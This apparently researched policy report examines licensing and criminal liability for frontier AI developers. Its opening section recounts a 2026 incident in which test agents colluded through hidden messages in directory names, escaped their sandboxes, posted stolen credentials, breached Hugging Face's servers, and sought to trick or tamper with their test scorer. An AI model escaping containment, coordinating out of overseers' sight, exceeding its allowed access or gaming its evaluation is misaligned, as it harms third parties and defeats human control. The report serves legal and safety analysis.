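# Professional Licensing and Criminal Liability for Gross Negligence in Frontier AI Development

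## Who answers today when a frontier model does harm

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of their models does harm, legal responsibility falls first on the company, which victims can sue and public authorities can seek to penalise. Professional licensing and criminal liability for gross negligence would also hold individuals responsible. A professional licence allows a named person to practise an occupation, and the body that grants it can withdraw it for misconduct or incompetence. Gross negligence is a failure of care so far below the expected standard that the law treats it as more than ordinary carelessness, and sometimes as a crime. A doctor in England whose gross negligence kills a patient can lose the right to practise and go to prison for manslaughter. The engineers and executives who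 build AI models need no such licence, and how far criminal law applies to them is unsettled.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Much of the current argument goes back to July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model set up to work through a task in many steps, using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. For the test, OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards it puts on released models, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made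 up 93% of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss with one another.

The agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a shared package manager that OpenAI hosted internally. Agents could fetch software packages from it, and it had a limited internet connection. They began leaving each other messages in its directory names, then exploited a previously unknown flaw to send their own traffic through that connection. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them for the others. Over the next three days, agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

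Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July, and that it disclosed this publicly the next day.

Three outside investigators then spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' conduct, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, they most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer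 worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. Agents had already found a way to work out the flags by cheating and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained this way, but OpenAI's internal version would not have rejected them because it never checked how an agent had reached its answer.

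For anyone interested in fault, the limits of that investigation matter as much as its findings. By agreement with OpenAI it covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI investigated itself. On what human beings knew, and when, the fullest public evidence is the company's own account, and parts of that account are unflattering:

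- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that Artifactory had been under an intruder's administrator-level control. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew of. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

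OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, goes further and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, whereas OpenAI's report attributes the discovery to the company's own alert of 19 July. Who noticed first matters for judging how good the monitoring was, and no court has yet tested either version.

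Other developers have had similar failures. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Anthropic reviewed its own test runs after the breach and disclosed three previously unnoticed intrusions from environments that staff wrongly believed were sealed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

### Why the victim did not sue

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Instead of making a legal claim, he asked OpenAI to release the agents' full activity records to researchers and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.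 The two companies then formed a partnership to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller firm that depends on the wider industry, and notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately.

Civil law leaves a gap, though, because it relies on injured parties to bring claims, and Hugging Face had good commercial reasons not to. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that had no part in the events, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Its founder told Politico he thought it important that somebody take action once Hugging Face had signalled it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

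### Civil, regulatory and criminal liability

**Civil liability** is liability to another party, usually for money. The most relevant branch here is tort, the law of wrongful injury. Under its ordinary rule, negligence, a defendant pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. The standard of care is the level of precaution the law expects of someone in the defendant's position. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that frontier developers already owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. In one of their hypothetical examples, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law.

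Some activities carry strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was well built. US courts apply the rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities and, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, are reluctant to add to it.

LASST's case is civil, although it relies on California's computer-access law, which is part of the state's Penal Code. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group seeks no damages but wants an injunction (a court order) barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. To counter the likely defense that the agents did the hacking, LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in effect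 since January 2026. Under that section, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

That removes one defence, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case. Its claim under the computer-access law is that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access, and the section does not establish what anyone knew. The section also concerns harm to the plaintiff, and LASST says that no autonomous agent has hacked it, as far as it is aware. It is unclear how a court will treat either point.

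**Regulatory liability** is liability to a public authority for breaking rules that apply to a business, even if nobody has suffered a loss. The authority can demand documents, seek financial penalties and ask for orders that change how the company works. Fifteen US states jointly demanded information from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which is conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also wants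 OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits that the court traces to the alleged misconduct. OpenAI said that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the claims.

Civil and regulatory liability are hard to separate in the United States because attorneys general often enforce public rules by filing ordinary civil suits. California's case is an example. In practice, the distinction depends on who brings the claim and for whose benefit.

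**Criminal liability** exposes a defendant to punishment by the state, which can include prison for a human defendant. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden than the balance of probabilities that decides most civil cases. Slabe argues that, unlike damages, a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and allows a court to put a company on probation, with orders to build a proper compliance programme under supervision.

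Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. A person who opens the wrong hotel room with a faulty key card does the same thing as a burglar, but without the burglar's intention. The required state of mind varies by offence, from intention to some degree of carelessness.

An intrusion plainly took place in the Hugging Face case, but on OpenAI's account no employee knew at the time that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. One agent showed something resembling guilty knowledge when it wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". A note like that from a human hacker would be strong evidence for the prosecution, but an AI system is not a legal person and cannot stand trial. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that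 depend on proof of human intent.

Criminal law also has strict liability, but the US Supreme Court has largely confined it to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties, as Slabe notes. Where the punishment and stigma are severe, the Court presumes that Congress meant to require fault.

### The company as defendant

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and stand trial, but it acts only through human beings and cannot be imprisoned. It is responsible for its own debts, and limited liability means that its shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If damages exceed everything the company has, some victims go unpaid. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this one of the main weaknesses of tort law for very large harms, because a company has no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss that it could never pay.

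Limited liability protects a company's owners only in their capacity as owners. An engineer whose own carelessness injures somebody can still be liable in tort, and a manager who commits a crime at work is still criminally liable. Individual employees stay out of most civil cases because their employer is usually liable for their torts too and has far more money.

Convicting a company requires a rule for deciding whose conduct and whose state of mind count as the company's. The United States and England use different rules.

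Under the US federal rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime if an employee, even a junior one, commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company is guilty however good its precautions were, which is one of Slabe's objections to the rule.

English courts traditionally looked only at the few people who counted as the company's "directing mind and will", usually its directors. In a large firm those people are rarely close to the events, so convictions were hard to get. Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under the Act, a company is guilty if a senior manager commits such an offence while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part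 of the business, or in deciding how it is run. Slabe, writing in August 2026, describes the senior-manager test as the general English rule.

Suppose it were a crime to knowingly let a test continue after the system being tested had started tampering with the network around it. According to OpenAI, the responders of 27 June had linked the suspicious activity to agents using Artifactory as a stepping stone, but the leaders above them did not understand what the message board meant. An American prosecutor could try to attribute the responders' knowledge to the company, whereas an English prosecutor would need to show that a senior manager knew, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that one did.

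Both rules require a human offender within the firm. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager, so if no person had the required state of mind, there is no crime to attribute to the firm. Legislators and scholars have proposed several ways around this, some aimed at individuals and some at companies.

### Whom the frontier AI laws can penalise

Since 2024 several legislatures have passed laws written for general-purpose models. The main duties of the American ones are to publish a frontier safety framework (the developer's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) and to report serious incidents. The penalties look like this:

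| Law | Whom it can penalise | Kind of penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Civil; only the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Civil | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
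| European Union, AI Act, article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Administrative fine, imposed by the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The New York figures are those that the law firm Cravath (2026) reported in January, after the governor signed the act.

None of these provisions creates a crime or sets a penalty for engineers, managers or directors as such. The EU's definition of a provider includes natural persons, so a lone individual who put a general-purpose model on the market could in theory be fined, but as the provider, a role normally filled by a company. In California, the revenue threshold makes even this case unrealistic.

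The American maximums are also low for companies of this size. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for the smallest developer it covers. The European maximum rises with turnover and is a much greater threat.

It is also unclear whether the American laws would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion at all. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, published three days after OpenAI's disclosure, which concluded that arguably none of the new state statutes did. This may be partly why state officials have turned to older, more general laws, which can apply more widely. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida's June 2026 civil suit over ChatGPT names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. California's suit names two OpenAI entities and no individual, but it lists 100 "Does",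 placeholders that let the state add defendants later.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that "someone should be held responsible" for an incident like this one may be asking for quite different things. The alert of 27 June is a convenient test case because a few people had to make a judgement and the consequences turned out to be serious.

The question of who may do this work should be answered before anything goes wrong. It covers whether the person advising on a live test of a dangerous model should need a qualification, and whether the company should need approval to run the test. A licensing system could settle both without deciding that anyone had behaved badly. It could also fail by licensing someone who then makes a poor decision.

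Whether carelessness is culpable depends on the quality of the decision, given what the person knew at the time. Letting a training run continue, for example, might have been a reasonable call, an ordinary mistake, or something much worse. The outcome does not settle which it was, because careful people sometimes cause disasters and reckless people often cause no harm. The answer also depends on what competent staff at other laboratories would have done, and the field is so young that there may be no agreed practice to compare with.

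Even a clear finding of carelessness does not settle who should answer for the harm. The candidates include the on-call responder, whoever gave all the agents the same Artifactory credential, the managers who resumed testing on 7 July, and the executives who set the pace of the work. Another is the company, which is usually the one held responsible at present. OpenAI's account refers to an internal team, on-call staff and leaders, so a reader who was sure that resuming the tests was grossly careless would still not know who decided to resume them.

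## Licensing the engineer

The OpenAI staff who decided in June and July 2026 whether dangerous tests should continue did not need a licence to do so. Doctors, engineers who approve bridges and nuclear reactor operators all need one for their work. These licences differ considerably, and the effect of licensing people who build AI models would depend heavily on which one was copied.

### The parts of a professional licence

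A full professional licence has six parts. The table sets out how each works in three American occupations.

| Part | Doctor | Civil engineer | Reactor operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right to practise | Diagnosing and treating patients | Offering engineering services to the public and approving designs that a state must review | Working the controls of a particular reactor |
| Agreed body of knowledge | Medical science and practice guidelines | An accredited engineering degree | Reactor theory and the plant's own systems and procedures |
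| Examination | National licensing examinations | Two examinations, with four years' experience | A written paper and a practical operating test |
| Duty that can override the employer's orders | Refusing work that would endanger patients | Refusing to approve an unsafe design | Shutting down a reactor that seems unsafe |
| Disciplinary board | State medical board | State engineering board | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself |
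| Power to strike off | The board can revoke the licence | The board can revoke the licence | The Commission can revoke the licence |

The overriding duty is the main difference between a licence and an ordinary qualification. A certificate may help an employee recognise a dangerous order, but the employee still has to obey or risk dismissal. A licensed employee has a legal reason to refuse, because obeying could end their career.

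Fewer engineers need a licence than the table might suggest. In 2001 a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, examined how American states license engineers. When a design needs a state's approval, only the person who authorises it must hold a licence, according to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM. Nearly all states also exempt engineers employed by a company. At the time about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, compared with 10% of electrical engineers.

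The authorising engineer stamps the drawings with a personal seal and so takes responsibility for them. In 1981 a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had approved a design change orally, assuming that whoever was in charge of that part would check it. According to Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), he argued in his defence that each engineer was responsible only for his own share of the work. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, holding that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every structural element in it.

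A reactor operator's licence is much narrower. Under Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, it covers a named plant, runs for six years at most and lapses if the holder stops working for the company that operates the plant. Holders have to keep passing tests while licensed. The Commission can therefore examine people on one reactor without deciding what every nuclear engineer should know.

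### Sharma's proposal

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants AI engineering to become a licensed profession like medicine. She blames harmful AI on engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. She intends training and examinations to address the lack of knowledge, and professional duties to counter the pressure from employers.

People who build commercial AI products would need a licence. Academic researchers and open-source contributors could be exempt, much as a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. Sharma is sure that training a model counts as AI engineering and thinks that configuring one probably does. She leaves a licensing board to decide whether compiling training data and testing models count too. The board could also create several grades of licence, as in medicine, where nurse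 practitioners now do work once reserved for doctors.

Those open questions matter a lot for frontier developers. A board might well treat an internal test like OpenAI's as research. In that case, the staff who handled the alerts would have needed no licence even under Sharma's scheme, although they made some of the most consequential decisions at the company that summer.

US states usually license professionals, but Sharma prefers a single federal board because AI products cross state lines so easily. Engineers and laypeople would sit on it. The board and the professional associations would write technical and ethical rules that she wants to be as detailed as psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare. AI degrees would have to include courses on safety, security and ethics.

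Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to the profession's disciplinary body. Sharma would model the penalties on those in medicine, which run from censure and compulsory retraining to loss of the licence. She would also adopt the seal, making whoever gave final approval to an AI product responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of training data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

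**Malpractice claims.** Malpractice is professional negligence. American courts have refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because theirs is not a licensed profession, as the ACM task force noted. Sharma expects a compulsory licence to change that. Courts would then judge an engineer's conduct against the profession's customary practice, as described by other experts, and people who were not party to the contract could sue for harm. She thinks compulsory records of engineering decisions would help plaintiffs show where the work went wrong, and that insurance would ensure there was money to pay them.

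The same standard would protect engineers who followed accepted practice, even if a jury disliked the result. It would also protect engineers who followed a minority view, provided that responsible experts supported it.

A licence would help engineers resist pressure from their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, Sharma argues, Meta could not make its engineers release the weights of highly capable models if the profession had decided this was against the public interest and prohibited it. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give managers a financial reason not to pressure staff into negligent or prohibited work. Because engineers would hold the licences themselves, they could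 also more easily leave and start a competing company.

An employer could still dismiss an engineer who refused, but a licensed replacement would be bound by the same rule and would risk the same penalty. This only works if the law reserves the task for licence holders and the profession has a clear rule about it. The licence does not have to be portable. A reactor operator's licence cannot be used at another company, but the operator can still shut down the reactor.

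In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of the proposal but doubted that it was feasible. Software engineering offers some evidence on whether it is.

### The software engineer's licence

Texas has required a licence to use "engineer" as a professional title since 1937. In June 1998 its engineering board added software engineering to the list of specialities. There was no examination in the subject, so the board relied on an existing waiver for people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree. By May 2002 the state had 44 licensed software engineers, according to an article in Communications of the ACM by a member of the board's advisory committee. He supported the scheme and thought it had gone smoothly.

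At about the same time, two professors at Rice University in Houston published *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* in Communications of the ACM. They had expected licensing to damage the teaching of computer science, but reported that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it in four years, though the university did rename its software engineering course "software construction".

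The ACM itself had come out against licensing in May 1999, when its governing council called the idea premature and ineffective. A year later it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. The ACM's explanation in Communications of the ACM gives two main reasons:

- The only legal route was the general engineering licence, whose examinations covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Studying these would take time away from more relevant subjects.
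- The public would read a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and the field knew too little to give one.

The task force also worried that examiners took about three years to update an exam, by which time much of it would be out of date. After legal challenges from candidates, examiners had switched entirely to multiple choice, which is a poor way to test judgement about safety. The pass mark would be set at minimal competence, because nobody would accept an exam that kept many people out of a field short of staff. The task force unanimously concluded that the existing engineering licence would be neither practical for software nor effective in protecting the public.

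The Texas engineering board and three engineering societies began campaigning for a national software engineering examination in 2007, and ten state boards wrote in support, as C+S Engineer reported. The examination was first held in 2013 and drew 81 candidates over five annual sittings, according to NCEES, the council that runs engineering examinations for the states. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 90 for architectural engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES discontinued the examination after April 2019.

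These numbers are weaker evidence about compulsory licensing than they seem. Almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and was exempt, so the licence gave them no right they did not already have. The NCEES official in charge of examinations made a similar point to NSPE, saying that it is hard to attract candidates if the boards are not regulating the profession. Sharma's licence would be compulsory for commercial work, so it should not run short of candidates. The episode is still discouraging for her, because it shows how easily a licensing law can pass with the usual exemption for company employees, which would cover nearly everybody at a frontier developer.

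### Objections to licensing AI engineers

**There is no settled body of knowledge.** The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because the field is new and its members agree on little. Sharma considers this a reason to create the profession, since doing so would push the field to mature. She points out that doctors do not always know why a drug works, yet medicine still benefits from rules against the worst practice.

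Her reply is convincing for plain errors, such as training a medical tool on unsuitable data. It is less convincing for the hardest question at a frontier developer, which is whether a model that has passed its tests is safe to release. Nobody knows the answer to that question, so a licensing examination cannot test for it.

Some of what went wrong at OpenAI involved easier problems, though. Computer security has well-established advice on isolating test environments and on shared credentials. A narrow licence for people who run dangerous tests, more like a reactor operator's than a doctor's, could already require an exam on that advice.

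The point about minimal competence is harder to answer. Frontier developers already choose their staff from many very able applicants, so an exam that screens out only the incompetent would hardly change who works there. Most of the benefit of licensing would have to come from the overriding duty and the disciplinary board.

**Teams build models, and no single practitioner is in charge.** The task force asked whether a software licence should cover designers, coders, testers, project managers or all of them, and found no sensible limit. An engineer's seal avoids this problem because only the person who seals the work needs a licence, and everyone else can work under that person. If the law had required a licensed engineer to sign off on resuming cybersecurity tests on 7 July, an identifiable person would have approved the decision.

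Someone signing off on an AI model would find it harder than a structural engineer does to know what they are certifying. A structural engineer can recalculate the load on a beam from the drawings, but no one can work out from the records of a training run how the finished model will behave in every situation. The signatory could honestly certify that the company ran certain tests, got certain results and followed its own rules, but not that the model was safe.

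**AI systems now write much of the code.** A model cannot hold a licence, and a licensing board could not deter it with the threat of losing a livelihood. If the law simply reserved AI engineering for licence holders, a coding agent that changed a training program would be practising illegally.

One solution is to treat the agent's output as the work of the person who supervises it. Engineering already has such a rule, which lets licensed engineers seal drawings by unlicensed staff whose work they have personally directed. But the rule assumes that the engineer can supervise the work. An engineer can read what three junior colleagues write, but not everything that dozens of agents produce overnight. To approve that output, the engineer would have to trust automated checks, some of which may themselves be AI systems.

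A board could limit how much work one person may approve, or require human review only for code that affects monitoring, safeguards or the isolation of tests. Both rules would slow development and be tempting to evade. It seems more promising to license people to make certain decisions than to license them to write code. A company can still require a person to decide whether to continue a test after an alert and whether to release a model, whoever or whatever wrote the software. The licence would have little to do with coding skill, and its examination would have to test whether candidates could tell when to distrust an automated report.

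**Incumbents could capture the system.** Economists have long suspected that licensed professions restrict entry to keep their pay high. American medicine is the standard example. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that the US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place. The country has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures are what one would expect if doctors had deliberately held numbers down, but they do not prove it.

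Sharma accepts that the danger is real but warns of the opposite danger too, since underfunded boards let bad practitioners carry on. She proposes a well-funded board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, open disciplinary proceedings, and antitrust enforcement against boards that shut out competitors. She would also consider giving enforcement to a separate body such as the Federal Trade Commission.

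A licensing board would be harder to keep independent in frontier AI than in medicine, which has practitioners in every town. A few companies employ a large share of the relevant experts, and Sharma herself reports that more than twice as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into universities in 2021. Even a non-practising board member might have worked for a frontier developer recently, or hope to work for one soon.

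### What economists have measured

The most ambitious estimate of the costs comes from Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*. They studied occupations that only some American states license, such as dental assisting, which Minnesota licenses and Wisconsin does not. Using a national survey, they compared states where an unusually large share of an occupation held licences with states where few did, after adjusting for general differences between states and between occupations.

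Going from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15% and cut employment in the occupation by 29%. The study estimated the resulting gains and losses by assuming that people would move into an occupation if licensing made it more attractive, and that customers would spend more on its services if licensing made them better value. Customers valued licensed work more highly, enough to offset 80% of the rise in price. On balance, licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore roughly 70% of the loss.

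Other studies look at price and quality directly:

- Research puts the rise in prices at between 3% and 13%, according to Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*.
- Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, used transactions from a large website for home improvement services. Customers paid more attention to reviews than to whether a tradesperson had a verified licence. Where the rules were stricter, Farronato and colleagues found higher prices and less competition but no more satisfied customers.
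- Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, found that licensing did not generally go with better consumer ratings, and in some cases went with worse ones.
- Early twentieth-century licensing of midwives reduced deaths among mothers and infants. Institute for Justice's *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* concedes this, although the group campaigns against licensing.

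In *Freeing Workers to Work*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Miron (2026) writes that the evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. This fairly summarizes the research on home repairs and similar trades, but the research on midwives is an exception, and an important one because the researchers counted deaths instead of reviews.

We can learn little about frontier AI from this research. Kleiner and Soltas say that their main findings are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolated to such occupations, they found that licensing raised what customers would pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. They also assumed that bad work harms only the customer, though they acknowledge that passers-by at a building site are an obvious counterexample. Hugging Face was also harmed as a third party,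 and ratings from satisfied ChatGPT users would not have reflected its loss.

Midwife licensing is a better comparison because the outcome studied was physical harm, but it may have reduced that harm by keeping untrained people out of the work. Frontier developers already have enough trained people. The main argument for licensing their engineers is that it would help them resist commercial pressure, and none of these studies measured that effect.

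### A failed safety test

Suppose a developer's frontier safety framework bars the release of any model that helps with serious cyberattacks in more than 2% of test attempts. A new model helps in 6%, and its launch is scheduled for Monday. A vice-president thinks the test is unrealistically strict and tells the engineer who ran it to sign the release form anyway.

Without a licence, the engineer can object, and a well-run company will listen. If the vice-president insists, the engineer's signature is an internal formality. She can refuse to sign, perhaps damaging her career, but the vice-president can then ask a colleague to sign or change the form. Some whistleblower law may protect her if she reports the matter, and the company may be in trouble for breaking its published framework, but no professional rule stops anyone from signing.

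Suppose the law requires a licensed engineer to sign off on a model before release, and the profession forbids signing when a required test has failed. The engineer can then refuse by citing the rule, and any licensed colleague who signs in her place risks being struck off. The company has to fix the model and test it again, or persuade a licensed engineer, with written reasons, that the test was faulty. The second option is needed because tests are sometimes wrong, and treating every failure as final would encourage companies to design tests that no model could fail.

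Suppose instead that the profession's rule says only that testing must be "adequate". The vice-president finds two respected researchers who agree that the test was too strict, and a more accommodating engineer signs. Under Sharma's standard of customary care, that engineer has a good defence, since he followed a minority view that responsible experts support. Licensing was meant to help his colleague refuse, but here it makes it easier for him to sign. This version may well be the more likely one until the profession has written specific rules about failed tests, because the field has so few settled practices.

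The vice-president does not need a licence in either version. A board could strike off the engineer who signed, but it would have no power over the executive who gave the order or the company that set the launch date.

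## Licensing the company and the model

Two other kinds of permission apply to the company instead of the engineer. A company licence allows a company to carry out an activity, such as training models above a set size. Model authorisation allows it to train or release one model after a review. A regulator could license a company and still refuse to authorise its next model.

Registration and after-the-fact audits are often called licensing too, but they are weaker. Under registration, a company tells the regulator who it is and what it does. In an after-the-fact audit, someone checks whether the company did what it should have done. If the regulator does nothing, a company that needs a licence or an authorisation has to wait, while a company that only has to register or accept audits can go ahead.

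American drug law uses both defaults. A company that wants to test a new drug on people submits its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can usually start after 30 days if the agency has not objected. To sell the drug, it must wait for the agency's approval.

### Drugs, reactors and airliners

| | New drug | Nuclear power plant | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the company | None at federal level; factories register | Operating licence, which covers the company and the plant together | Production certificate for the manufacturer, operating certificate for the airline |
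| Permission for the product | Approval of each drug | The same operating licence | Type certificate for the design, airworthiness certificate for each aircraft |
| What the applicant submits | Trial results, manufacturing details, proposed label | Safety analysis of the plant and site, emergency plans, proof of competence and funds | Drawings, calculations, results of ground and flight tests |
| Who decides | FDA | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
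| What the evidence must show | Safety, and effectiveness in well-controlled trials | Reasonable assurance that the public has adequate protection | Compliance with the design rules and no unsafe feature |
| How permission ends | Withdrawal after a chance for a hearing; immediate suspension for an imminent hazard | Order to change, suspend or revoke the licence | Grounding order, or suspension or revocation of the certificate |

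Withdrawing permission can be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the result and the agency did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

A nuclear licence depends on the operator as well as the reactor. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, a problem that a review of the reactor's design would not have revealed.

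Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design separately from the company that builds it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the design from March 2019 to November 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault. The FAA's concern this time was Boeing's ability to build the plane properly, and it barred the company from raising its production rate.

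The 737 MAX also shows how much a regulator can depend on the applicant. The FAA had delegated many of its checks to Boeing employees. Boeing made an automatic flight-control system more powerful during development, and a US House committee found in 2020 that it had withheld crucial information about the system from the FAA. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more, at least at first, because they have most of the expertise and computers needed to run the tests.

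### How the idea reached frontier AI

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away if a company broke the agency's safety standards.

Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed setting safety standards, requiring developers to register and report so that regulators could see what they were doing, and enforcing the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to release frontier models or even to develop them. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep the licence, a company would have to manage risks, test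 models before release and report incidents.

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 model bill, combined permits with a new federal office, hardware monitoring, and both civil and criminal liability, according to thezvi's summary in *RTFB*. By then political support was weakening. Altman himself told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

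Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 and referred to a Senate committee, is narrower than the 2023 framework. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems, sometimes with classified methods, as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains. Developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

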